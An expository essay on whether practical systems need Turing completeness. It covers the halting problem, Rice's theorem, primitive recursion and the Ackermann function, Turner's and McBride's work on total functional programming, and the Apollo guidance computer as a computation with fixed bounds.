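# Does a powerful system need universal computation? Turing completeness, practical usefulness and verification

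## What universal computation is, and what is in dispute

A computing system is Turing complete, or universal, if it could carry out any computation that a Turing machine can, given unlimited time and memory. Alan Turing described this simple imaginary device in 1936, and as far as anyone knows it can compute whatever any computer can. Almost every programming language in general use is universal. A few are not, usually because their designers left out loops that can run without limit, so that every program is certain to stop. These are restricted languages, and some computable functions cannot be programmed in them.

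People disagree about how much a language loses when it is restricted to less than universal computation, and about how much the restriction helps in practice. The program that steers a spacecraft to the moon has to read sensors, do arithmetic and fire engines, and it is not obvious that any of this needs the full power of a Turing machine. If it doesn't, a weaker language is attractive, because no general method can answer certain questions about programs in a universal language, the best known being whether a given program ever stops.

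### Turing machines and the universal machine

Turing modelled his machine on a person doing sums on squared paper (in 1936 a "computer" was usually a person). In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) argued that such a person can take in only a limited number of symbols at a glance and has only a finite number of "states of mind", and that anything more elaborate can be done by writing more on the paper. The resulting machine has a tape ruled into squares, each blank or bearing one symbol. It is always in one of a finite number of states and scans one square at a time. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a fixed table specifies which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next.

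Addition shows how simple a Turing machine's steps are. De Mol (2018), in *Turing Machines*, writes the number n as a row of n + 1 ones, so 3 and 4 become rows of four and five ones, separated by a single zero. The adding machine erases the leftmost one, moves right until it reaches the zero, changes that zero to a one, then returns to the left end and erases another one. This leaves a single row of eight ones, which represents 7. The machine has four working states and one halting state.

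The Church–Turing thesis, the claim that Turing machines can compute everything that any computer can compute, has no proof. It could hardly be proved, because it equates an exact notion with an informal one. The evidence for it is that other people's definitions of computability from the same years, which look nothing like Turing's, turned out to cover exactly the same functions, and that nobody has found a counterexample since. Turing's definition sets no limit on the length of the tape or on how long the machine may take to compute a function.

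Each machine so far does one job, because its table is part of its construction. Turing noticed that a table is only text. He coded its lines as strings of letters and the letters as digits, so that a machine that prints 010101... forever becomes a 47-digit number. Turing's universal machine keeps the text of another machine M's table in one region of its tape and a record of M's tape and current state in another. It reads M's state and current symbol from the record, finds the matching line in the table, writes a new record with the change made, and repeats. These steps involve only finding, comparing and copying symbols, but they are enough to reproduce the behaviour of any Turing machine. A computer that loads software works on the same principle.

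A system is Turing complete if someone can set it up to imitate any Turing machine. To prove this, it is enough to show that the system can imitate one universal Turing machine. Even some modest systems are Turing complete, including the rules of the card game *Magic: The Gathering* and Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Turing completeness therefore doesn't measure speed or usefulness, and a system that has it may still perform badly at every task people care about.

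### The halting problem

Some programs never stop. For example, a program that checks the numbers 3, 4, 5 and so on until it finds an even prime will run forever. The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program stops on that input, and no algorithm solves it.

To prove this, suppose somebody has written a program H that takes the text of any program and an input, and always correctly answers "stops" or "runs for ever". We can use H to write another program, D. Given the text of a program P, D uses H to check whether P stops when its input is P's own text. If H answers "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H answers "runs for ever", D stops. When D runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H answers. H is wrong in either case, so no such program can exist.

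In Turing's own version, machines were supposed to print digits forever, and he proved that no machine can determine which of them will. He also proved that no machine can determine whether another will ever print a given symbol, a problem De Mol describes as very close to the modern halting problem.

If a program stops, anyone can find this out by running it and waiting, but no method reliably identifies every program that never stops. Waiting is not enough, because a program that has run for a year may stop tomorrow.

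### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the American logician Henry Gordon Rice extended the halting result to every non-trivial property of what a program computes. He proved that, for any such property, no algorithm can always correctly determine whether an arbitrary program in a universal language has it. A property concerns what a program computes if programs that give the same outputs on the same inputs, and run for ever on the same inputs, either all have it or all lack it. It is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. Examples are "returns zero on every input" and "adds two numbers correctly".

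The proof turns any such algorithm into a solution of the halting problem. Suppose an algorithm decides some non-trivial property, and suppose that a program that loops forever on every input lacks that property. (If such a program has the property, the same argument works with the opposite property.) Since the property is non-trivial, some program A has it. To find out whether a given program M stops on a given input x, write a new program B that, on any input y, first runs M on x, discards the result, and then runs A on y. If M stops on x, B gives the same results as A, so B has the property. If M does not stop on x, B loops on every input, so it lacks the property. We could therefore find out whether M stops on x by giving the algorithm the text of B, without running B. No algorithm can decide this for every M and x, so the supposed algorithm does not exist.

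Rice's theorem is about a single procedure that has to work for all programs. It is still possible to prove something about one particular program, preferably one written with the proof in mind. For example, no algorithm can identify all the programs that add one to their input and return the result, but it is easy to see that a program consisting only of "return x + 1" is one of them. The theorem also allows a checker that answers "yes", "no" or "cannot tell", as long as it sometimes answers "cannot tell". It follows from Gödel's incompleteness theorems that a given set of axioms leaves the behaviour of some programs open, but engineers don't have to write those programs.

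The theorem also doesn't cover properties of a program's text, as opposed to its behaviour. matklad's *Primitive Recursive Functions For A Working Programmer* gives the example of whether a program is shorter than four kilobytes, which one can check by counting. Whether a program stops within a thousand steps on a particular input is also outside the theorem. This isn't a property of the function the program computes, because two programs can compute the same function at different speeds, and one can find the answer by running the program for a thousand steps.

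### Weaker machines, and what each can do

Many levels of computational power lie between a light switch and a universal machine, and the dispute over what useful systems need is largely about where in that range they fall.

Finite-state machines are near the bottom. They have states and a table, as Turing machines do, but no tape to write on. A finite-state machine reads its input once, one symbol at a time from left to right, and accepts or rejects it when the input ends, so it always stops. Two states are enough to tell whether a string has an even number of symbols. The machine switches between them at each symbol, and its final state shows whether the number is even.

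Such a machine cannot count without limit. matklad considers strings made of a single 1 with equally many zeros on either side of it. If a machine with fewer than a million states could recognise exactly these strings, it would accept a million zeros, a 1 and a million more zeros. While reading the first million zeros, it would have to return to a state it had already been in. Repeating the zeros it read between those two visits would make the left side longer than the right, but the machine would still finish in the same state and accept a string that it should reject. A machine with more states would fail in the same way on a longer string. A Turing machine can easily recognise these strings by erasing one zero from each end until none are left.

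Much further up are the primitive recursive functions, which can be computed with loops whose number of passes is fixed before the loop starts. They are built from zero, adding one, using one function's result as another's input, and these bounded loops. A loop of y passes adds x and y if it starts with x and adds one on each pass. It multiplies them if it starts with zero and adds x on each pass. Repeated multiplication gives powers in the same way. In 1967 Albert Meyer and Dennis Ritchie described a small programming language called LOOP that computes exactly these functions, and Douglas Hofstadter invented another, BlooP, for his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). Every loop in BlooP begins with an instruction of the form "loop at most N times". Programs in either language always stop because each loop does.

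This restriction is much less confining than it sounds, because many searches that appear open-ended have a limit. For instance, a bounded loop can find the next prime after x, because Euclid's proof that the primes never run out also shows that there is one greater than x and no larger than x! + 1 (x! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to x). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* (2020), the primitive recursive functions include virtually all those that occur in ordinary mathematics outside logic and computability theory. They also include functions that grow far too fast to compute in practice, such as 2 raised to the power 2^n, which takes only a few lines of LOOP to write.

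BlooP becomes universal if it also allows loops that try 0, 1, 2 and so on until some condition holds, with no limit on how far they may go. Hofstadter calls the extended language FlooP. The functions it can compute with programs whose searches always end are the general recursive functions, which are the same as the functions computable by Turing machines that always stop. No program needs more than one unlimited search. The American logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1936 that every computable function has a program that makes a single unbounded search and otherwise uses only primitive recursive operations.

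The standard example of a function that needs that loop is the Ackermann function, after Wilhelm Ackermann, who published the original version in 1928. In the simpler form due to the Hungarian mathematician Rózsa Péter, three equations define it:

- A(0, n) = n + 1
- A(m + 1, 0) = A(m, 1)
- A(m + 1, n + 1) = A(m, A(m + 1, n))

The calculation always ends, because at every step either the first number goes down, or it stays the same and the second goes down, and this cannot continue for ever. The values grow faster with n as m increases. With m = 1 the function adds 2 to n, with m = 2 it roughly doubles n, and with m = 3 it gives 2^(n + 3) − 3. With m = 4 it gives towers of powers, and A(4, 3) is already 2^(2^65536) − 3. Each increase in m adds another layer of looping. Any one LOOP program has a fixed depth of nested loops, which limits how fast its results can grow, and A(n, n) eventually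 outgrows every such limit. The Ackermann function is therefore computable but not primitive recursive. Speed of growth matters here because any function that a program can compute within a primitive recursive number of steps is itself primitive recursive.

Adding the Ackermann function to LOOP, and then other missing functions one by one, would never give it every function that can be computed by a program that always stops. Any language whose programs all stop leaves out at least one such function. To see why, list the language's programs that turn one number into another as g0, g1, g2 and so on. Consider the function that takes a number x, runs program number x on x, and adds one. It is computable, and the computation always ends because every program in the list stops. But its result differs from that of g0 at 0, from that of g1 at 1, and from that of every other program at that program's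 own number, so no program in the language computes it. A universal language can compute every computable function, so it must include some programs that run for ever.

### Real computers are finite

No physical computer is strictly universal, because its memory is finite. A computer with one gigabyte of memory and no other storage has about 2^8,000,000,000 possible memory contents. Mathematically it is a finite-state machine, though one that can keep running without fresh input and so can loop forever. Its halting problem can be solved by running it until it either stops or returns to a complete state it was in before, after which it will repeat itself forever. One of these must eventually happen, but it may take more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. A question can therefore be decidable, meaning that some algorithm would always eventually answer it, without being feasible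 to answer.

One reason to speak of universality, even though real machines are finite, is that a program's text usually does not mention how much memory there is. The same program gets further on a larger computer, and the unlimited tape describes what it would do if memory were never the obstacle. De Mol adds that the idealisation ensures that no function counts as uncomputable merely because a computation ran out of time or space. It also makes the negative results strong, since no computer that anyone could build will compute a function that no Turing machine computes. Still, "universal" describes a language or a design better than it describes a physical computer. Because real machines are finite, nothing needs universality, but this settles very little, since by the same reasoning nothing needs LOOP either.

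### What "needs" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "needs", which runs together at least three different questions.

One question is whether any program in a restricted language computes the required function, that is, turns the task's inputs into the right outputs. In LOOP, a program exists for addition but not for the Ackermann function. The question is mathematical and has a definite answer, but the answer depends on the language. Some other languages in which every program stops can compute the Ackermann function.

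Which language programmers should write in is a separate, engineering question. The answer depends on how long the program gets, how awkward it is to supply a bound for every loop, what tools exist, and how much work it takes to prove the program correct. A programmer may have good reasons to write an addition routine in Python, which is universal, even though addition doesn't require a universal language.

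Another question is whether the finished system must run arbitrary programs from outside. A web browser must, because web pages include programs in JavaScript, a universal language. Even if a lift controller's makers wrote it in C, which is also universal, the controller itself is not universal, because no sequence of button presses makes it compute the digits of π. Requiring a browser to run every program to the end is also a much stronger demand than letting it stop a program after a certain number of steps.

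Three views have some following. The first is that useful programs do not need universality. On this view, a task worth doing either has a time limit or divides into an endless series of steps that each end, so programmers could use languages where every computation stops and prove more about their programs. The second view is that a general or learning system must be universal, because its makers cannot list in advance the procedures it will have to discover and carry out. The third is that the distinction changes little in practice. matklad argues that a program that stops after a billion years is no better than one that never stops, and that restricted languages allow plenty of programs that run that long. He adds that people who praise a language for not being Turing complete generally want something else from it, such as the same result on every run.

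The case for restricted languages and the case for universal learners conflict less than they appear to, and both could be right. People who think flight software can do without unbounded loops are discussing which language to use for a known function. Those who think a learning system must be universal usually mean that it must be able to run procedures nobody had written down when it was built. matklad's objection challenges both positions. If every real computation gets cut off at some point anyway, it is unclear what the first group gains by forbidding endless loops, or what the second would lose if they were forbidden.

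## The case that useful programs do not need universality

David Turner, the British computer scientist who designed the programming language Miranda, made the best-known case for giving up universality. Miranda is a functional language, so a program in it is a list of equations that define functions. The computer runs the program by replacing expressions with their equals until only an answer is left. People can reason about such a program much as they do in school algebra. In *Elementary Strong Functional Programming*, Turner (1995) argued that endless computations spoil this kind of reasoning.

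In Miranda, e − e is not always 0 as it is in algebra, because evaluating e may never end, and then evaluating e − e never ends either. Proofs by induction need an extra case for the same reason. The logical "and" also splits into four different operations, depending on what happens when evaluating one of its inputs never ends. If every evaluation ends, there is only one "and", ordinary induction works, and the order of evaluation cannot change the result, so a compiler can use whichever order is fastest. Turner called this approach strong functional programming, but the name now used comes from the title of his later paper, *Total Functional Programming* (2004).

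Languages in which every program stops already existed, notably the type theory of the Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf, but Turner thought them too complex for first-year students. He wanted a language in which programmers write no proofs, so the compiler would have to determine from a program's text that it stops.

### Three rules that make every program stop

One of Turner's rules is that every built-in operation must return an answer on every input. He sets 0/0 to 0, for example. An empty list has no first item, so the operation that takes the first item of a list either returns a default value supplied by the programmer or returns a result marked as possibly missing.

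Another rule is that types must be covariant, which here means that a data type may not contain functions that take that same type as input. Without this rule, a program could run forever even if none of its functions were recursive. Suppose each value of a type called "silly" is a wrapper around a function from silly values to numbers. Let f be the function that unwraps a silly value and applies the function inside to that same silly value. The definition of f doesn't mention f, so f isn't recursive. But if we wrap f and apply f to the wrapped value, f unwraps it, gets f, and applies f to the same wrapped value again. This repeats the original call, so the program never finishes.

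The remaining rule is that a recursive function, one defined in terms of itself, may call itself only on a part of its input. Turner's example adds up the numbers in a tree by adding the number at the root to the totals for the two subtrees. A finite tree can be split into subtrees only finitely many times, so the calculation ends. For a whole number, the "part" is the number one below it, so f(n + 1) may use f(n).

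This is primitive recursion, extended from numbers to lists, trees and other data. Because functional languages are higher-order, meaning their functions can take and return other functions, the rules also allow the Ackermann function, which isn't primitive recursive.

### What higher-order functions add

A loop in LOOP carries numbers from one pass to the next. In a higher-order language it can carry a function instead, which makes it possible to compute the Ackermann function using only bounded loops. Write A(m, n) as Aₘ(n), so that each m has its own function of n. A₀ adds one to its input, and Aₘ₊₁(n) is the result of starting from 1 and applying Aₘ a total of n + 1 times. For example, A₁(n) starts from 1 and adds one n + 1 times, giving n + 2. Let I be the operation that takes any function g and returns the function of n that starts from 1 and applies g a total of n + 1 times. I needs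 only a bounded loop. Applying I m times, starting with A₀, gives Aₘ. This takes another bounded loop, whose running value is a function. *A circular version of Gödel's T and its abstraction complexity* (2020) uses a construction of this kind.

The Austrian logician Kurt Gödel published a system of this sort in 1958, now called System T. It has whole numbers, functions of every order, and primitive recursion that can return numbers or functions. *Church's Thesis and Functional Programming* (Turner, 2006) restates Gödel's result that System T can express every function that can be proved total in Peano arithmetic, the usual first-order axioms for whole numbers, including induction. *A refinement of a part of Gödel's theorem on provably total functions* (Thibau, 1995) gives a detailed proof of the converse, that every System T function from numbers to numbers can be proved total in Peano arithmetic,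 so the two classes of functions are the same.

Szudzik (2010), in *On the definability of functionals in Gödel's theory T*, describes the same functions in another way, as "<ε₀-recursive", where ε₀ is the length of a certain infinite ordering. The Ackermann calculation ends because the pair (m, n) keeps moving down an ordering in which every descent is finite. Longer orderings of this kind justify more complicated recursions, and System T covers the recursions justified by orderings shorter than ε₀. Peano arithmetic can prove that every descent ends for each of these shorter orderings, but not for ε₀ itself.

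System T can compute any function for which Peano arithmetic can prove that some program computing it always stops. This matters more to Turner's case than the Ackermann function, which nobody needs in practice. Logicians have found computable functions for which no such proof exists. But an engineer who wants to prove that a program returns the right answer must also prove that it stops, and if Peano arithmetic is enough for that proof, System T can compute the function. Turner's own language is a little stronger because its data structures can contain functions.

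### Rewriting ordinary algorithms

Gödel's result concerns functions, but programmers also care about algorithms, since two programs for the same function can differ enormously in speed. Turner called it an open question whether his rules allowed all the algorithms people need, and he tried some examples.

The quick way to raise x to the power n is to square x and halve n, with an extra multiplication by x whenever n is odd. This recursion goes from n to about n/2, and the rule only lets it go to n − 1. Turner's solution is to turn n into a list of its binary digits, lowest first, and to recurse on the list instead:

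- pow1(x, empty list) = 1
- pow1(x, 1 followed by rest) = x × pow1(x², rest)
- pow1(x, 0 followed by rest) = pow1(x², rest)

For 3¹³ the list is 1, 0, 1, 1. Successive calls square the base, giving 3, 9, 81 and 6,561, and the 1s in the list mark which of these to multiply, so the result is 3 × 81 × 6,561 = 1,594,323. An exponent of a million has only 20 binary digits, so the method is as quick as before. The function that produces the digits now does the halving, and Turner assumes that function is built in. That seems fair, since computers store numbers in binary.

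Quicksort takes the first item of a list, divides the others into smaller and larger ones, and sorts those two lists in the same way. The rule does not allow this, because the two lists are new ones and not parts of the old list. Turner replaces quicksort with treesort, which puts the items one by one into a tree, going left at each node if the new item is smaller and right if it is larger, and then reads the tree from left to right. Given 4, 2, 6, 1, 3, quicksort compares 4 with each of the others and then 2 with 1 and 3. Treesort makes the same six comparisons in a different order. Every version of quicksort has a treesort that makes the same comparisons, so the change does not make sorting slower.

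Turner estimated that about 80% of the algorithms people ordinarily write already obey his rules. He conjectured that, with practice, programmers would find a way to recode all the rest without making the algorithms slower. He gave no count to support the 80%, so it is best taken as an experienced programmer's impression.

Turner admitted that Euclid's algorithm was difficult to express naturally. To find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, it replaces them with the smaller one and the remainder from dividing the larger by the smaller, until the remainder is 0. From 1,071 and 462 it goes to 462 and 147, then to 147 and 21, then to 21 and 0, so the answer is 21. The algorithm stops because the remainder gets smaller every time, but not always by exactly one. Turner called his solution for such cases a "sledge-hammer". If one can compute an upper limit on the number of steps, one can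 add a counter that starts at the limit and goes down by one at each call. The compiler accepts the program because the recursion is then on the counter. In Euclid's algorithm, the smaller of the two starting numbers can serve as the limit, because the remainder falls by at least one each time.

Turner and Alastair Telford tested the idea in a research project from 1996 to 1999. In a final report, also titled *Elementary Strong Functional Programming* (2000), Turner wrote that quicksort, Euclid's algorithm and several others obeyed the rule only after rewriting that seemed "non-obvious and rather unnatural". The project turned to building a better checker, which Telford and Turner describe in *Ensuring Termination in ESFP* (2000). It works out how large each argument of a recursive call can be, compared with the original input. The checker then looks for an argument that never grows in any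 of the calls and shrinks in at least one, sets aside the calls where it shrinks, and repeats the test on the others. This test accepts Euclid's algorithm as people normally write it.

The 80% figure depends on one very simple rule. A more sophisticated checker raises it, but the halting problem prevents any checker from reaching 100%. In a 2003 mailing-list message, *on termination*, the computer scientist Conor McBride accepted that limit but thought that a total part of Haskell, Miranda's successor, would contain plenty of useful programs.

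The conjecture about speed has weaker support, at least for primitive recursion that handles only numbers. The logician Yiannis Moschovakis cites Loïc Colson's 1991 proof that any primitive recursive program for finding the smaller of two numbers must take at least 1,000 steps on either (1, 1000) or (1000, 1). The obvious method, counting both numbers down together until one reaches 0, takes very few. Moschovakis also proved that some fast algorithms for the greatest common divisor have no equally fast primitive recursive version built from the same basic operations. Neither result settles the conjecture for Turner's language, which has higher-order functions and can take several arguments apart at once. Turner's rules allow the program that counts both numbers down.

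### The step-bound theorem

Turner's counter also works in languages other than his own. Suppose a Turing machine computes a function f and, on every input x, stops within b(x) steps, where b is primitive recursive. Then f is also primitive recursive, so even LOOP, which has no higher-order functions, can compute it. matklad proves this by building a primitive recursive program that simulates the machine.

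The program has to describe the machine's whole situation with numbers. Each state gets a number. If the tape contains only 0s and 1s, with blank squares counting as 0, cutting it just to the right of the scanned square gives two more numbers. The left part, read as a binary number, is L. The right part, read backwards in the same way, is R, so the square next to the cut gives the last digit of each. For example, if the left part is 1011, L is 11 in decimal. If the right part is 01 followed by blanks, R is binary 10, which is 2. The endless blanks only add zeros at the front. The scanned symbol is the remainder when L is divided by 2.

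One step of the machine is now simple arithmetic. If the machine is in state 0, scanning a 1, and the table's entry is "write 0, move left, enter state 1", then halving L and dropping the remainder gives the new L, 5. Doubling R and adding the symbol just written gives the new R, 4. A move to the right works similarly, with digits passing from R to L.

Next, we pack the state s and the two tape numbers into a single number, 2ˢ × 3ᴸ × 5ᴿ. In the example, the machine goes from 2⁰ × 3¹¹ × 5² = 4,428,675 to 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5⁴ = 303,750. We define "step" as the function that turns each such number into the next one and leaves the number unchanged once the machine has halted.

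This function is primitive recursive. Unpacking a number c means counting how many times 2, 3 and 5 divide it. None of these counts can exceed c, so a bounded loop can find them. Bounded loops can also compute the halving, doubling and remainders. The table has finitely many entries, and arithmetic can choose between them by computing "if p then u, otherwise v" as p × u + (1 − p) × v, where p is 1 for true and 0 for false.

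To compute f(x), the program computes the number encoding the machine's starting configuration with x on the tape, applies "step" to it b(x) times, and reads the answer off the result. The machine has halted by then, so any extra passes change nothing. The number of passes, b(x), is fixed before the loop starts, which is all that LOOP requires, and this completes the proof. The construction fails for the Ackermann function because no primitive recursive b is large enough.

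For practical programs, the limit b can be extremely large. matklad suggests 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the input. For an input of only ten bits this is 2¹⁰²⁴, which is more than 10³⁰⁸, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. For even shorter inputs, one can add a large constant. Any computation that somebody will see finish is well within this limit. So, in the purely mathematical sense of "needs", no useful program that ends with an answer needs universality.

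The theorem doesn't provide a practical program, because the numbers it packs into exponents soon become enormous. The practical equivalent is an ordinary interpreter that counts steps and stops at a limit. Choosing that limit is easy for sorting, and for control software such as a spacecraft's, where every calculation has a deadline. It is harder for an open-ended search, such as one for a mathematical proof, where the program may stop just before it would have succeeded. A limit as large as 2 to the power 2ⁿ also does not answer matklad's objection.

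### Codata and programs that run for ever

Turner argues that a language in which every program terminates can still be used to write an operating system, which is supposed to run until somebody turns it off. He distinguishes data, which are finite, from codata, which may be endless. He treats an operating system as a function from a stream of requests to a stream of responses, where both streams are codata.

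A simple controller has the same form. Let s be what the program remembers and r the latest sensor reading:

- control(s, r followed by rest) = command(s, r) followed by control(next(s, r), rest)

The equation has no final case, so the stream of commands continues as long as the readings do. But if "command" and "next" are total functions, each command takes only a finite amount of work once its reading has arrived.

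Programs produce codata by corecursion. A recursive function must remove a piece of its input before it calls itself, whereas a corecursive function must first output a piece of its result and can then call itself on any input. For example, "ones = 1 followed by ones" is allowed and defines an endless stream of 1s, but "x = x" is not allowed because it never produces a first item. The compiler must also keep data and codata types separate, because a program that tried to add up an endless stream would never finish.

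Proofs about streams also become fairly short. To prove that two streams are equal, one shows that their first items are the same and that their remainders are again a pair of the same form. Turner uses this method, called coinduction, to prove in a few lines that reflecting an infinite tree twice gives back the original.

The endless stream of prime numbers is harder to program under Turner's rules. Turner conceded that such a program would need a bound on the distance from each prime to the next, since otherwise the compiler cannot verify that another prime will follow. *Turner, Bird, Eratosthenes* (Gibbons, 2025) tests Turner's conjecture that programmers could adapt everything to his rules on an elegant version by the computer scientist Richard Bird. Bird's program gets the primes by removing the composite numbers, and gets the composite numbers by multiplying the primes it has already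 found. The primes up to p supply every composite number up to p², so the program keeps going only if the next prime after p is always less than p². This is true, but it is a theorem of number theory that a simple checker cannot establish from the program's text. The programmer would have to give the compiler a proof, which is hard work, or have it accept the theorem without one. Gibbons found Turner's vision appealing but feared that it was "still some way off", even after 20 years.

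A restricted language can still compute the primes by using Euclid's much cruder bound, so the problem is one of convenience. Gibbons showed that an elegant program can be correct for reasons that an easy, automatic check will miss.

Turner counted the loss of Turing completeness as a disadvantage, but one he thought people could live with. An interpreter for a total language cannot be written in that language, but he pointed out that it can be written in a stronger total language. He added that the language's compiler can still be written in the language itself, which he considered far more important. He described a choice between security, where all programs stop, and universality, which allows some additional programs that stop but also "silly programs which fail to terminate". Computer scientists had chosen universality four decades earlier, and he suggested that it might be time to reconsider.

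### McBride's reply: universality without giving up totality

McBride, who also favours total languages, thinks this concedes too much. In *Turing-Completeness Totally Free* (2015), he writes that people like him are prone to "a false confession" that total languages lose Turing completeness.

His argument separates describing a computation from running it. In Agda, a total language, he represents a recursive definition as a function that returns either an answer or a request for the function's value at another argument, with instructions for what to do with the reply. For a Turing machine, the function takes the machine's current state and tape. If the state is halting, the function returns both as the answer. Otherwise, it computes the next state and tape and requests the value there. Each call takes a single step and stops, so the function is an ordinary total program, and it can completely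 describe any Turing machine, including those that never halt.

One of several ways to run it is what McBride calls the petrol-driven semantics, and others call fuel. The user supplies a number of units, and each recursive call uses one. The result is "yes" with an answer, or "no" if the fuel ran out first. This is the bounded loop of the step-bound theorem, except that nobody has to know in advance how much fuel will be enough. More fuel can turn a "no" into a "yes" but never the reverse, so the user can keep adding fuel for as long as they are willing to wait.

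Another way uses codata, following the computer scientist Venanzio Capretta. It represents a computation as an object that, each time it is inspected, gives either "now" with the answer or "later" with the rest of the computation. A machine that never halts gives "later" forever, which is valid codata. McBride writes an unbounded search through 0, 1, 2 and so on in this form. By Kleene's theorem, bounded loops and one such search are enough to compute every computable function, so a total language can express all of them this way.

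This is consistent with the proof that every total language leaves out some total function, because that proof concerns programs whose type guarantees a number for every number they receive. McBride's search has a different type, which allows either a number or an endless series of postponements. The unlimited loop is outside the language, in the person or system that keeps asking for the next step. A Turing machine's table also specifies only single steps. McBride concedes that a pedant could call the language Turing incomplete on these grounds, but he thinks the objection mainly shows that people shouldn't call a language Turing complete or incomplete without explaining how they assume its programs are run.

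McBride argues that the real difference between total and universal languages is what a programmer can promise. In a total language, a function from S to T always returns a T. A programmer who cannot prove this gives the function a weaker type, such as the one with "now" and "later", which shows users that it may never return a result. If somebody later proves that the function stops on every input, another construction in the paper turns it into an ordinary function with the full guarantee. In a universal language such as Haskell, a function's type does not show whether it always returns a result.

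I think this is a better argument than the claim that useful programs can do without universality, because it holds even if some useful programs turn out to need universality. But it also means an inspector can no longer conclude that every computation in a piece of software will finish just because the software is written in a total language. The inspector has to check the types and whatever outside the language determines when to stop running further steps.

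## A flight to the moon as a computation with fixed bounds

A flight to the moon is the usual example of a difficult practical task that seems not to need universal computation. The example can be checked in detail because the Apollo programs survive and some of their programmers have described how they worked. The trouble the computer had during the first landing also shows how much a guarantee that its programs would stop would have helped.

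### The Apollo computer

Each mission to the moon carried two nearly identical computers, one in the command module, which stayed in lunar orbit, and one in the lunar module, which landed. According to American Scientist's *Moonshot Computing* (2019), each computer had 36,864 words of fixed memory for programs and 2,048 words of erasable memory for calculations in progress. Each word had 16 bits, including one for error checking, and each computer executed about 40,000 instructions a second.

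The Instrumentation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed the computer and wrote its programs. In *Some Funny Things Happened on the Way to the Moon* (2002), Battin, who was in charge of the software, recalls that workers made the fixed memory by threading wires through magnetic cores. This took about six weeks, so nobody could change a program in the last two months before a launch.

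Eyles, who wrote part of the landing software, explains how the computer shared its time in *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer* (2004). A scheduler called the Executive, designed by Hal Laning, kept a list of jobs with priorities and always ran the most urgent one, suspending any other. Each job needed one of eight "core sets", small blocks of memory that recorded how far the job had got. Jobs with a lot of vector arithmetic also needed one of five larger blocks. A second program, Waitlist, started very short tasks at set times. Hardware signals could interrupt any of this work to run the autopilot or read the keyboard.

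Whenever the main engine was in use, a short task read the accelerometers, scheduled a big job called SERVICER, and scheduled itself to run again two seconds later. SERVICER updated the position and velocity, worked out the guidance commands, set the throttle and attitude, and refreshed the displays. This cycle has no last pass, but each pass does a finite amount of work, so it fits Turner's scheme for endless programs built from total functions.

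### The flight as bounded loops

The coast from the Earth to the moon takes about three days. While the engine is off, gravity does almost all the steering, so a program can predict the path by cutting the coast into short steps. Three days are 259,200 seconds, or 25,920 steps of ten seconds:

```
repeat 25,920 times:
    a        := gravity(position, time)
    velocity := velocity + 10 × a
    position := position + 10 × velocity
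    time     := time + 10
```

Here "gravity" adds up the pulls of the Earth, the moon and the sun. A real navigation program would use a more accurate formula, which might compute gravity four times per step instead of once, but the number would still be fixed. A slow machine can also do the work. Battin gives 1.1 milliseconds for a double-precision multiplication on the Apollo computer. If each step needs 100 of them, the multiplications for the whole coast take about 48 minutes.

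To show that this loop is primitive recursive, we can treat every quantity as a whole number, for instance a distance in metres with an extra digit for its sign. Addition and multiplication are primitive recursive. To divide a by b and round down, a bounded loop can look for the largest q such that q × b is no greater than a. A similar loop finds square roots, which the gravity calculation needs for distances, and a table or a polynomial can give the moon's position at any time. The body of the loop combines finitely many of these operations, so it is primitive recursive too. It changes seven numbers: three for position, three for velocity, and the time. We can pack them into one, as in the proof of the step-bound theorem. If "step" is the packed version of the body, and S(k) is the packed result after k passes, then:

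- S(0) = start
- S(k + 1) = step(S(k))

This has the form of a primitive recursion, and the program's answer is S(25,920). But computing the coast doesn't need primitive recursion. The number of passes is constant, so a programmer could replace the outer loop with 25,920 copies of its body. If all the numbers have a fixed size, the small loops inside the body can be written out in the same way.

There is a shortcut for an orbit around a single planet or moon, because the orbit is an ellipse and Kepler's equation, M = E − e sin E, relates time to position. M is the time since the closest approach, expressed as an angle; e, between 0 and 1, measures how elongated the ellipse is; and E is an angle that gives the position. There is no simple formula for E, so programs start with a guess and improve it. Newton's method replaces E with E − (E − e sin E − M)/(1 − e cos E). For e = 0.5 and M = 1,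 a first guess of 1 becomes 1.5765, then 1.5002, then 1.4987, and the next correction is smaller than a millionth.

A loop written the natural way, "repeat until the correction is tiny", has no limit on the number of passes, and rounding errors could make the guesses alternate between two values forever. A cap of 20 passes guarantees that the loop stops, but not that the last guess is accurate. Bisection is slower but guarantees both. The sine of an angle lies between −1 and 1, so E must lie between M − e and M + e, an interval no longer than 2. Since E − e sin E increases with E, a test at the midpoint shows which half contains the answer. After thirty halvings, the interval is shorter than two billionths, whatever the orbit.

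Predictions drift, so the program also has to correct them with measurements. Battin's group first planned to collect all the measurements and process them together, which is cumbersome on a small computer during a long flight. For Apollo they instead used a method now called a Kalman filter, which updates the previous estimate with each measurement as it arrives. The filter tracked nine numbers, six for position and velocity and three for unknowns such as the location of a lunar landmark.

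For each measurement, a Kalman filter computes what the instrument should have read, compares this with the actual reading, and corrects all its estimates in proportion to the difference. The corrections are larger when the old estimate is uncertain and the instrument is accurate. With nine unknowns, the usual textbook form takes roughly 180 multiplications per reading, and this number doesn't increase as the flight goes on. On Apollo 8, in December 1968, Jim Lovell measured dozens of angles between stars and the horizons of the Earth and moon. Battin reports that by the last sightings, about 35,000 miles from the moon, the onboard estimate was almost identical to the one from ground tracking.

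According to Eyles's times, the Apollo 11 landing took 12 minutes and 35 seconds from ignition to touchdown, or about 378 two-second cycles. Nobody knew that number beforehand, because Neil Armstrong flew past a rocky crater to find a better spot. But the propellant would have run out eventually, and a limit of 1,000 cycles would have left more than 20 minutes to spare.

### Brooks and the Kalman filter

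In *AI/ML Is Not Uniquely Powerful Enough To Need Controlling*, a December 2017 post, the roboticist Rodney Brooks made the related observation that people got to the moon and back without artificial intelligence or machine learning. He was arguing against special rules for AI research, and he presented machine learning as one of several technologies that can reach the same goal.

Someone on Twitter objected that Apollo did rely on machine learning, because Kalman filters use Bayesian statistics. Brooks called this "a silly argument" and replied that the filters estimate the state of a system and use nothing learned beforehand from a dataset.

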